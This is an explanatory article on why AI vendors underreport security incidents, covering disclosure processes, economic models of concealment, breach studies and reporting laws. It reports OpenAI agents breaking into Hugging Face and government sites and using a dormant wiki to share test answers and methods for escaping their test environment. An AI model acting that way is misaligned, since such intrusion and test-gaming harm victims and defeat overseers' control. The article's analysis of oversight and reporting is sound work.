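# Why AI Vendors Underreport Security Incidents, and How Reporting Rules Can Counter It

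## How an AI security failure does or does not reach the public record

AI vendors, the companies that develop or sell AI models, services, assistants and agents, have security failures like any other software business. Outsiders break into their systems, researchers find flaws in their products, and in 2026 some vendors' own agents broke into other organisations' systems. (An agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision.) The vendor is usually the first to learn of a failure and often decides who is told next. Underreporting is the gap between the failures that happened and those that reached the people or authorities meant to hear of them.

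### Flaws, break-ins and where the software runs

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security. A security incident is an event in which someone or something breaks it. Many vulnerabilities are never exploited, and an attacker with a stolen password can cause an incident without any flaw in the software. The best-known public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), covers only vulnerabilities, so a vendor can document a flaw there in full without mentioning that someone exploited it.

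How much a vendor has to tell its users depends on where the software runs. Microsoft Word on a laptop is installed software. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in it, the laptop stays exposed until its owner installs the update, so Microsoft has a practical reason to notify the owner. Word in a browser is a hosted service that runs only on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft can repair it for everyone without telling anyone. The CVE Program, which runs the CVE list, also used Word to explain this distinction in its *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024). Most chatbots are hosted services, while coding assistants often have a part that runs on the user's own machine.

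*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious outsider exploits a flaw and the operator of the system is the victim. This assumption fits poorly when a vendor's agent breaks into someone else's systems, because the vendor is then the source of the intrusion. The clearest case so far involves Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agent until OpenAI stated that its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), dated 21 July. A full report needed information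 from both companies, because Hugging Face had the traces of the break-in and OpenAI had the means to explain it.

### One flaw, from discovery to scanner alert

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. For example, suppose a vendor sells an AI assistant that people install on their laptops to read their e-mail. An independent researcher discovers that a suitably worded message makes the assistant send private files to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions.

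At this point the researcher alone decides what happens. If she loses interest, the vendor knows as little about the flaw as its customers do, and nobody has concealed anything. If the vendor's own staff had found the flaw, knowledge of it would start inside the company and might never leave it.

A person who finds a security failure in an AI product needs somewhere to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for a reporting channel at 264 AI vendors and found none at 96 of them (36%). The person can also report the failure to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. If they give up at this point, neither the vendor nor its users learn of the failure, though the vendor is partly responsible for not knowing.

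Once a report arrives, the vendor's analysts decide whether it is accurate and whether it describes a security problem. The second question is often harder with AI products, because the same input can produce different behaviour each time. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reports, accepts a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. A threshold like this saves reviewers from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in three. An attacker who made three independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. If the analysts reject the report, only the researcher and the vendor know of the flaw.

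The researcher still has some leverage, since she can publish. When vendors find flaws themselves, they accept that the finder may publish. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other companies' software, allows publication if the other company has not acted with appropriate diligence.

If the vendor accepts the report, it decides when to build a fix, and until it does, users face a risk they don't know about. The vendor may then release the fix in a routine update without disclosing it, which is called a silent patch. This protects users who update promptly, but others don't know they should hurry, and anyone whose files have already leaked has no reason to check.

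The alternative is a security advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. The vendor also decides whether to issue one, and can have a good reason to wait. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* acknowledges that knowledge of a flaw can help attackers if the people running the software cannot protect themselves, and the CVE Program's workshop notes describe fear of enabling attackers as the usual complaint about publishing early. This argument for waiting is strong before a fix exists but weakens afterwards, because attackers can often work out the flaw by studying the update, while customers wait for someone to tell them that the update matters.

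The next step after the advisory is the CVE record, an entry with a unique number in the public list. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these numbers, and many are vendors with the first right to number flaws in their own products. OpenAI (2025) is one, and its assignment policy covers flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA must not number a flaw that it does not intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or soon will be, so a vendor's silence at the advisory step carries over to the CVE list. If an advisory appears but no record follows, security teams that work from the list do not learn of the flaw, even though it is described on the vendor's website.

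In the last step, a vulnerability scanner automatically compares the software on an organisation's machines with published records and raises an alert when a product and version match. The CVE Program therefore requires every record to name at least one product that is, or may be, affected, and recommends naming the versions that contain the fix. If those details are wrong or missing, the scanner can miss a flaw that is already public. When it does raise an alert, the organisation's administrators decide whether to install the update, and their colleagues will probably never hear about the alert.

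If the assistant had been a hosted service, most of the final steps would be unnecessary. The customer would have nothing to install or scan, so the vendor would lose its practical reason to publish. Finding out whether anyone's files had leaked before the repair would require the vendor's logs.

An agent's break-in at another organisation may never go through this route, because the incident to report is the agent's action, and there may be no flaw in the vendor's product to number. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out a process for such cases, but it is voluntary, so the vendor also decides which cases it covers.

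### Four ways to lose an incident

An incident may stay off the public record because the vendor has not detected it. In October 2026 OpenAI added four cases of agent misbehaviour to a public page. All four dated from June, but OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Some evidence is also kept only for a limited time. EU law requires certain AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up in small steps.

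Staff may also see an event and not recognise it as a security matter. In September 2026 outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The agents had used it to exchange test answers and methods for escaping their test environment. Visitors from OpenAI's own network appeared on the wiki on 21 June and the posting stopped the next day, which suggests that someone at the company had noticed. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. It explained that it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour that a model's developer did not intend) largely as a research question, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. This choice of category determined whether the public would hear of the episode. OpenAI's position is not absurd, since the episode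 does not fit cleanly into any of the reporting categories in the EU's code of practice either, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes.

A vendor can also detect an incident, recognise it as one and decide not to report it, which is what most people mean by concealment. This gap in the public record is the hardest to measure because outsiders cannot count the incidents that vendors withhold.

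Finally, a report may be late or incomplete. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that OpenAI took months to disclose that its agents had breached an Australian Medicare portal. In one of the four cases that OpenAI added in October, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, but the published account does not name the website. There may be good reasons to omit the name, but without it an outsider cannot ask the site's owner what happened.

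### What a count of incidents can and cannot tell

The first three losses multiply:

reported incidents = true incidents × detection × recognition × reporting

Detection is the share of true incidents that the vendor notices. Recognition is the share of those that it treats as security matters, and reporting is the share of recognised incidents that it passes on. Take 200 true incidents in a year, with invented shares of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The vendor notices 100, recognises 60 and reports 30:

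200 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30

The overall reporting rate, the share of all incidents that reached their intended audience, is then 30 out of 200, or 15%. Of the 170 missing incidents, the vendor never saw 100, misfiled 40 and knowingly withheld 30. A law that ended deliberate withholding and changed nothing else would therefore raise the number reported to 60 and leave 140 unreported. Perfect detection would also give 60 if the vendor kept misfiling and withholding incidents at the same rates.

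Lateness has no term of its own because a late report eventually arrives, but lateness makes the count depend on the day someone takes it. Anyone who tallied OpenAI's June incidents at the end of September would have missed the four cases the company added in October. An incomplete report enters the count but may be of little use to the reader.

The formula is true by definition, since each share is a fraction of the incidents that passed the previous stage. Outsiders see only the 30 reported incidents. A vendor would show the same total if it had 30 incidents and reported them all, if it had 200 but noticed only 30 and reported those, or if it noticed and recognised all 200 but withheld 170.

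Changes in a vendor's reported total over time are also hard to interpret. Suppose the vendor with 200 incidents improves its security and has 150 the next year, while better monitoring raises its detection rate from 0.5 to 0.8. Its reported total rises from 30 to 36, so its security appears to have worsened. This could well happen in practice. Forlini reports that OpenAI said after its 2026 incidents that it had extended its monitoring for misalignment to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, and a company that monitors more of its agents' activity should expect to find more incidents. Comparing vendors also requires knowing the amount of use or number of runs behind each count, because 30 incidents in a million runs is a worse result than 30 in a hundred million.

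How much these gaps matter depends on who is relying on the data. Users need it soonest, because they must decide whether to install an update, change their passwords or switch off an agent. Even a perfect report is of little help to them if it arrives three months late. A company choosing between two vendors can wait longer, but it needs incident rates that it can compare.

A complete but confidential count of incidents may help regulators more than a few detailed public stories when they decide whom to investigate and whether an existing rule works. The Next Web notes that reports under the EU's code of practice go to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, so a vendor can report an incident in full without its customers hearing about it.

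Insurers set premiums from how often incidents occur and what they cost. An insurer that assumed the 30 reported incidents were the only ones would estimate the expected loss at 15% of its true value, if the unreported incidents cost as much on average as the reported ones. Researchers can do more with a few detailed reports than with many that lack detail. To judge whether an attack on one agent would work on others, and therefore which defence to build, they need a record of what the agent read, which tools it used and what it stored in memory.

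## Economic models of why a vendor stays silent

Once a vendor's staff have recognised an incident as a security matter, someone at the company has to decide whether to report it. Economists model this decision as a comparison of expected costs. These simple models explain why a large fine may produce few reports, and why a reporting duty can discourage a vendor from monitoring its own systems.

### What silence costs

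Let D be what the vendor loses by disclosing an incident, for example through lawsuits, departing customers and the time its staff spend answering regulators. Silence costs nothing if the incident never comes out. With probability p someone exposes it, and the vendor then bears D anyway, plus a sanction S for having hidden it. A vendor that cares only about expected cost stays silent when

p(D + S) < D

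The smallest sanction that removes the advantage of silence is therefore

S = D(1 − p)/p

Suppose disclosure would cost the vendor €5 million. If the vendor expects one hidden incident in ten to come out, the sanction has to reach €45 million. If it expects one in two to come out, €5 million is enough.

| Chance of exposure (p) | Sanction needed when D is €5 million |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | €495 million |
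| 0.1 | €45 million |
| 0.25 | €15 million |
| 0.5 | €5 million |
| 0.9 | €0.56 million |

Independent detection is thus a substitute for fines, and often a more practical one. Laws cap fines, and a start-up with €10 million in the bank cannot pay a €45 million fine. A fixed cap also works worst on the incidents that a vendor most wants to hide. With a maximum fine of €15 million, a 25% chance of exposure is enough to make a vendor disclose an incident if disclosure would cost it €5 million. If disclosure would cost €50 million, the chance of exposure has to be about 77%.

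Whistleblowers, outside evaluators and insurers could each raise p without any change in the fine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators a safe harbour, a promise that nobody will punish them for testing in good faith. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, which would give someone outside the company a technical account of the incident.

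Lowering the disclosure cost, D, also reduces the sanction needed. If confidential reporting to an authority cut the vendor's disclosure cost from €5 million to €500,000, the sanction needed at p = 0.1 would fall from €45 million to €4.5 million. However, customers may then not be told about the incident.

### Why silence does not give a vendor away

The calculation so far leaves out what customers might conclude from silence. If they assumed the worst of any vendor that published nothing, hiding an incident would be pointless. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller who offers a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but cannot lie. A buyer who hears nothing should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would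 have gained by saying "at least three". The seller, knowing this, discloses the true number.

Economists use the term unravelling when silence becomes untenable for one seller after another. For example, five AI vendors might have had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents last year and be able to prove it. If they all stayed silent, customers would assume an average of two each, so the vendors with zero and one would gain by publishing. The other three average three incidents, so the vendor with two would publish next, followed by the vendor with three. Customers could then infer that the only silent vendor had four. By this argument, no reporting law is necessary.

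Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and treats anything withheld as very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom assumes that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding. Neither assumption holds for security incidents. Disclosure costs D, and a customer who has heard nothing from a vendor does not know whether an incident occurred.

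A vendor also cannot easily prove a clean record. The apple buyer can open the box and count, but customers have no similar way to check a vendor's statement that no incidents occurred. For products whose quality is hard to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty against a visible event. A carmaker, for example, can promise to pay if the car breaks down. An AI vendor could promise to compensate customers for any breach of their data, but customers can claim only for breaches they know about, so the promise is worth little without independent detection.

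Accounting researchers have modelled how investors react to silence when a manager may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Managers with good news disclose it, while those with bad news stay silent, as do those with no information. Investors mark down a silent company, but not as far as they would if they knew it had the worst possible news, because some silent managers have no information.

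A small example shows how much silence this doubt allows. Suppose that vendors' security records score from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), with every score equally likely, and that half of all vendors know their own score. Customers assume that a silent vendor has the average score of all silent vendors. In equilibrium that average is about 41, and every informed vendor with a lower score hides it. If 90% of vendors know their score, the cut-off falls to 24. Even at 99% it is 9, so roughly one informed vendor in eleven still stays silent, and unravelling is complete only when customers are certain that every vendor knows its score.

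Customers can therefore learn something useful without learning about any particular incident. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* presents a related model in which the cut-off below which a company withholds news falls as investors become more likely to know whether the company has received information. For an AI vendor, the equivalent would be a verified statement of which systems it monitors and how often it reviews the logs. If customers knew that a vendor reviewed every agent run, it could no longer use ignorance to explain its silence about an incident.

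All of these models assume that the audience reasons correctly about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment where one player held private information and could disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Corporate purchasing is very different from a laboratory game, but an AI vendor's customers get even less feedback than the players did, since they never learn of a well-hidden incident and so can't correct their opinion of the vendor.

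Doubt about what a vendor knows also affects when it discloses. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) shows that a company may delay when investors do not know whether or when it became informed. Bad news from elsewhere in the market can prompt immediate release, because the company's own news may then be better than what investors already assume. Jung and Kwon use the same logic to detect concealment. If investors learn bad news independently and managers then publish something less alarming, the managers probably already had the information they published. This inference needs care with AI vendors, because several disclosures soon after an outside exposure could mean either that the vendor had been withholding the incidents or that the exposure led it to search its old logs.

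### Good reasons to wait

A security notice, unlike an earnings forecast, also informs attackers. In *Network Security*, Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010) model this problem for a firm that has already sold its software when a flaw comes to light. If the firm announces the flaw and issues an update, customers who install the update are safe, but the announcement helps attackers work out the flaw and use it against customers who don't.

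Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of finding a flaw unaided and an 80% chance once the firm has announced it. If the firm does nothing, all its customers face the 20% risk. If it announces the flaw, customers who update face no risk and the rest face 80%. The expected number of victims falls only if more than three quarters of customers install the update, and those who don't are worse off even then. A law that forced firms to announce every flaw immediately would therefore do harm wherever customers update slowly.

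*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* supports a delay with an end date. In its model, a social planner sets a protected period during which the vendor can prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. The length of the period affects how quickly the vendor works and how good the patch is, so a body such as CERT/CC can use the prospect of disclosure to influence vendors. Immediate disclosure would expose users before they had a remedy, while an unlimited period would give the vendor little reason to hurry.

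Vendors have other legitimate reasons for holding back. In the first days after a break-in, a vendor may not know what the intruder took, and a hasty notice can alarm the wrong customers. If a vendor's own AI agent broke into another organisation, that organisation may not want to be named. Too many trivial reports can also make the important ones easier to miss. These are reasons to limit or delay what a vendor publishes, but they are much weaker reasons to tell no one, since an authority can receive a provisional report in confidence and wait for the details.

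### Compulsory reports and audits

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model a law that requires companies to report breaches to an authority instead of the public. The model represents the economy as two identical firms. Each decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects, and a breach at one can spread to the other. When a firm reports a breach, the authority can warn others and so reduce the spread. But the reporting firm bears the disclosure cost and gets none of the benefit of its own report, so without a legal requirement, firms in the model report nothing.

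The authority responds with random audits and sanctions unreported breaches that it finds. Laube and Böhme calculate that firms will report if the chance of an audit is at least

D/(D + S)

This is the rule from the start of the section, applied to a case where only an audit can reveal an incident. A reporting law without audits therefore fails in this model, however large the sanction. Credible auditing may also be expensive. If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the authority has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so half would mean over 40,000 audits in each period.

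Raising the sanction would reduce the number of audits needed. However, Laube and Böhme point out that an auditor can establish that a breach happened and went unreported, but not whether the firm knew about it. They assume that firms miss 20% of their breaches, and call this optimistic. Take a firm that reports everything it detects and has a disclosure cost of €5 million. With a 50% audit rate and a €5 million sanction, it pays €10 million each for half of the breaches it missed. With a 10% audit rate and a €45 million sanction, it pays €50 million each for a tenth of them. The average is €5 million per missed breach in both cases, but the higher sanction could bankrupt a few firms that had concealed nothing.

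Laube and Böhme conclude that audited reporting is worthwhile when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs firms little, firms detect most of their breaches and the authority makes good use of what it learns. They say that the last condition lacks empirical evidence. Their model assumes that audits cost the state nothing and find every breach, which makes the policy look better. But it also counts fines as a loss to society, although the money goes to the state, and leaves out the losses of individuals, who might have changed a password or frozen a bank card if they had known. Including those losses would probably strengthen the case for reporting.

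### The advantage of not looking

A legislator can spare honest but ignorant firms by making the duty to report begin only when a firm becomes aware of an incident. That is fairer, but it gives firms a reason to avoid looking for incidents.

If D is again €5 million and p is 0.1, a vendor that never discovers a breach has an expected cost of €500,000, because it bears the €5 million only if an outsider exposes the breach. If the vendor discovers the breach and the sanction is large enough to make it report, it pays the full €5 million. Discovery therefore costs it an extra €4.5 million, before counting monitoring. Without a sanction, discovery would add nothing to the expected cost, because the vendor could keep quiet about what it found. A heavy penalty for knowing concealment can therefore lead a vendor that would have hidden incidents to stop looking for them, and the public learns no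 more than before.

Vendors do have strong reasons to look for incidents. A company that finds an intruder early can stop the theft, and one that finds its agent misbehaving can correct it before a customer is hurt. The argument predicts only that vendors will limit monitoring where they stand to lose more from knowing than they gain. OpenAI learned of three of its June 2026 incidents in August or September, so a reporting deadline that runs from awareness would have started then, whatever the reason for the delay. OpenAI later decided to extend its monitoring despite the incentive not to look, which suggests that a vendor's wish to control its own agents can outweigh that incentive.

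Outside detection also helps with this problem, but a bigger fine for concealment does not. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the cost of discovering a breach falls from €4.5 million to €2.5 million, because a vendor that does not look now expects to pay half of D anyway.

The opposite approach is to punish every unreported breach, whether or not the vendor knew about it. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, find that firms required to share information spend too much on detection and too little on prevention. A compromise would keep the awareness trigger but require minimum logging and monitoring, and treat a vendor that neglected them as if it had known about the breach. An auditor can check whether logs exist much more easily than establish what a company knew on a given day.

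### What is different about AI vendors

Economists wrote the security models above for installed software or for companies in general. A hosted service has none of the slow updaters in Choi, Fershtman and Gandal's model, so the main argument for keeping quiet after the fix disappears. Hosting also lowers p, because outsiders have no update to take apart and compare with the previous version. Silence is therefore easier for a hosted vendor but less justified. Some justification remains, because a prompt injection that works on one assistant may work on a competitor's, and retraining a model may make an attack less reliable without stopping it. These risks are a reason to leave the attack text out of the notice, but the vendor could still tell customers that the flaw existed and whether anyone had used it.

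When an agent breaks into another organisation, the victim can see the traces but also has to find out whose agent it was, which Hugging Face could not do alone. If victims notice half of such break-ins and can trace a fifth of those to a vendor, p is only 0.1, and the sanction needed is back at €45 million for a disclosure cost of €5 million.

Disputes over definitions, such as whether OpenAI's German wiki episode was a research matter, weaken the sanction itself. Suppose that, once an incident comes out, there is only a probability r that the authority decides the vendor had a duty to report it. The sanction needed becomes

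S = D(1 − p)/(pr)

With r = 0.5 it doubles, from €45 million to €90 million at p = 0.1. Defining reportable incidents in advance would thus have the same effect as doubling the fine, and would be fairer to a vendor that is honestly unsure. Vague categories also limit unravelling, because customers can infer little from silence about an event that the vendor may never have classed as an incident.

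The effect of competition over trust is harder to assess. Grossman argues that where new sellers can enter freely, good ones will disclose to set themselves apart, and AI vendors do advertise their safety. But an AI vendor that publishes its incidents while its competitors do not may look like the one with the most incidents. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and expect greater transparency to help competition and public trust. A rule that bound every vendor would lower D, because a report would no longer single out the company that made it.

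Trout and colleagues estimate that three providers supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. This concentration may lower D, because unhappy customers have few alternatives, or raise it, because each provider has so much business to lose. It more clearly raises the value of reporting, because when thousands of products run on the same model, one flaw can reach all of them. Laube and Böhme find compulsory reporting most worthwhile under that condition.

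### Numbers that nobody has

The €5 million figure and its probabilities are invented. A regulator can use the models to predict whether a change will make vendors more or less likely to report, but not by how much, and cannot use them to show that a particular vendor has hidden an incident. The models also treat a company as a single person calculating whether to report. In a real company, an engineer may close a ticket without telling the lawyers, who might have insisted on a report, and a fine meant to change the board's calculations will not directly affect that engineer.

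The decision also depends on managers' estimate of the chance of exposure, which may be far from the true one. Outsiders can approximate part of D, for example from how a company's share price moves when a breach becomes public. But the true value of p is the share of hidden incidents that eventually come out, and calculating it would require counting the incidents that stay hidden.

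## Market studies, surveys and interviews on concealed breaches

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld but that later came out. Their sample covered 276 cyber-attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They classed an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then exposed it. These outsiders included customers whose data had gone missing and the hackers themselves.

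Forty-seven attacks met this test. In another 86 cases, an outsider also broke the news, but the company replied that the damage was immaterial or did not respond. Companies announced the remaining 143 attacks (52%) themselves, no later than the day an outsider discovered them.

| | Company disclosed the attack | Company withheld it | Company called it immaterial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 | 86 |
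| Share price after 3 trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% | +0.27% |
| Share price after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% | +0.95% |
| Average severity (0 to 10) | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 |

The price changes are measured relative to the whole market, and only the falls for withheld attacks are statistically significant. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose mild attacks and withhold severe ones.

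However, part of the larger fall could be investors punishing the company for hiding the attack, since they may wonder what else the managers have kept from them. Two measures that do not depend on the share price also suggest that withheld attacks were more serious, but the evidence is weak. Their severity scores were only 0.6 points higher. The damage that companies later reported averaged 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but only 32 of these cases had a damage figure, so the difference could be chance.

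Investors seem to punish companies more for being exposed by outsiders than for disclosing late. Companies that waited at least two weeks and then announced the attack themselves saw their shares do no worse than those of companies that announced sooner. When an outsider exposed an attack that the company had known about for more than two weeks, the shares fell by 4.8%. The groups are small (20 and 30 cases), but they suggest that a company that has withheld an incident can still benefit from disclosing it before someone else does.

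### When managers decide to speak

Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before managers disclose. They used Dye's model, in which the markdown for silence is the probability q that the company is hiding an attack, multiplied by H, the average loss from hidden attacks. A manager gains by disclosing only if the attack costs the company less than this markdown, so the largest loss worth disclosing is

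T = q × H

H is 3.56%, the average fall for withheld attacks. The average loss from disclosed attacks is 0.72%. If those losses are spread evenly between zero and T, their average is half of T, so T is 1.44% and q is about 0.40.

By this estimate, managers disclose an attack when investors already see a 40% chance that one has occurred. The figure is neither the share of attacks that companies disclose nor the chance that a hidden attack becomes public. It also depends on the assumptions. The method gives only a minimum of 20% without the assumption of an even spread, and 69% with the companies' own damage figures.

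Other results support the idea that companies disclose more when outsiders are watching. Companies that disclosed attacks had an average of 14.1 stock analysts following them, compared with 9.9 for companies that withheld news of attacks. Companies also withheld more often when their top executives held a lot of shares and options, which fits the view that managers are protecting the share price.

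The study also gives a rough idea of how likely a hidden breach is to be exposed. Amir and colleagues compared the publicly known breaches in each industry with anonymised totals that Verizon had gathered from security firms. About 38% of breaches in the information industry were publicly known, around eight times the average, so the average must have been near 5%. Both figures include breaches that companies announced themselves, so a hidden breach was probably even less likely to become public.

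### Stolen data for sale

Brau, Itkonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Web and Capital Markets*, looked for hidden breaches without waiting for someone to expose them. The dark web is a part of the internet that requires special software and conceals its users' identities, and criminals sell stolen data there. The study tracked offers to sell the data of companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 2020 to early 2025. When a breach was disclosed, the offers had typically peaked about 16 weeks before the announcement.

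They then searched for similar surges that were not followed by an announcement. A surge counted if offers were more than three standard deviations above the company's own average in at least three of four consecutive weeks and the company disclosed no breach within a year. They found 245 of these "shadow breaches", compared with 215 disclosed breaches. Share prices fell by an average of 3.5% over the following five weeks, almost the same fall as Amir and colleagues found for withheld attacks.

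But the same study casts doubt on the idea that disclosed attacks are milder. Brau and colleagues examined 81 disclosed breaches that were preceded by a strong enough surge. Shares fell by only 0.75% after the announcement, but by 5.25% after the surge began, on average 29 weeks earlier. Share prices had apparently begun to reflect the news long before the companies announced it. If so, the 0.72% in the calculation above is far too low and the 40% estimate is invalid. Amir and colleagues checked for an early fall in price, but only over the ten days before the news.

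Some shadow breaches may not be new or real, because sellers sometimes advertise old or invented data. Two of the five authors also work for Cyber Intelligence House, which collected the data and sells it. A surge of offers does not show that the company knew of a breach. Brau and colleagues estimate a 42% probability of disclosure for companies whose annual reports mentioned monitoring for cyber threats and 14% for the rest. Companies that monitor may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many undisclosed breaches had gone unnoticed at the company.

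Disclosure delays are easier to measure. Brau and colleagues describe a breach of the MOVEit file-transfer service that exposed the data of 30 listed companies. The earliest disclosures came four to five months later, and the largest group of companies took more than a year. In a wider set of 977 disclosed breaches, only 385 announcements gave the date the company learned of the breach. Among companies that gave their dates, the average notification delay was 89 days.

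### What breach-notification laws changed

Every US state now requires companies to tell people when a breach may have exposed their personal data. The states passed these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with those that did not yet. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) makes this comparison using US Federal Trade Commission figures on identity theft for 2002 to 2009, and estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Corporate breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so the reduction amounts to about 2% of all identity theft.

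Even this small effect is uncertain. The 2008 draft of the same study found no statistically significant reduction, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Please read more carefully* (2008) objected when the trade press took that as proof that the laws had failed. The figures also depend on victims coming forward, so if notices prompt more victims to complain, the figures hide some of the laws' benefit. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues against treating the laws as one policy, because they differ in who must receive a notice, who can enforce the duty and how likely harm must be to trigger a notice. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the question of effectiveness "far from settled".

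Identity theft is an indirect measure of reporting, since a law could greatly increase reporting without stopping many thieves. Using a more direct measure, Amir and colleagues found that companies incorporated in states that required reports to the attorney general withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere. The first group contains only 51 attacks, and the state of incorporation is a crude guide to which law applies, because the duty to notify usually depends on where the affected people live.

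Of the 215 disclosed breaches that Brau and colleagues studied, 127 first appeared in reports to state attorneys general and only 44 in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. Many state laws require a report once a breach affects a certain number of residents, whereas the SEC requires one only if the company judges the incident to be material. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it if state law clearly required a report than if the decision was left to their discretion. Companies thus seem to report some breaches under a numerical threshold that they would not report under a rule based on judgement. But state breach laws protect personal data, so they may not cover an attack that makes an AI agent delete files or break into another system.

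### Why there may be no written report

Even a company that discloses a breach may leave little record of how it happened. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators about what happens after a breach. In the United States, attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and its lawyer out of court, and a related rule protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. Companies often have an outside lawyer direct the technical investigators so that these protections cover the investigation.

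Schwarcz and colleagues found that under this arrangement, lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend security improvements and strictly limit which of the client's staff see the investigators' conclusions. Lawyers also frequently refuse to give written documentation to insurers, regulators or the police. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion study that added commercial data and a practitioner workshop, found that lawyers often advise investigators not to write a formal report at all.

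Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, guidance from a law firm, maintains that lawyers' goal is "not to hide adverse facts" but to let people analyse an incident candidly without opponents later taking their words out of context. This concern is reasonable, because an investigator who expects a first guess to be quoted in court will be careful about writing it down. But the resulting loss of information is hard to reverse, since a regulator auditing the company later cannot obtain a report that nobody wrote. Missing records would also make it harder to produce the forensic reports that Trout and colleagues want insurers to require.

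According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), Schwarcz and colleagues would strengthen confidentiality for incident response and combine it with new duties to collect and share forensic evidence. A company could then document a breach thoroughly without giving plaintiffs evidence to use against it. The interviews cannot show how often lawyers prevent reports that would otherwise be written. They also concern ordinary cyber-attacks, but an AI vendor that expects lawsuits would have the same reasons to follow such legal advice.

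### What security staff say in surveys

Surveys reach the people who handle breaches, but security companies pay for most of these surveys and benefit from alarming answers. Bitdefender, which sells security software, surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in 2026. About half had experienced a breach or other security incident in the previous 12 months. Of these, 55.2% said that someone had asked them to keep a breach confidential even when it should have been disclosed (Sussman, 2026, *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?*). That is roughly 28% of everyone surveyed, but Bitdefender's website advertises the result as "55% of security teams".

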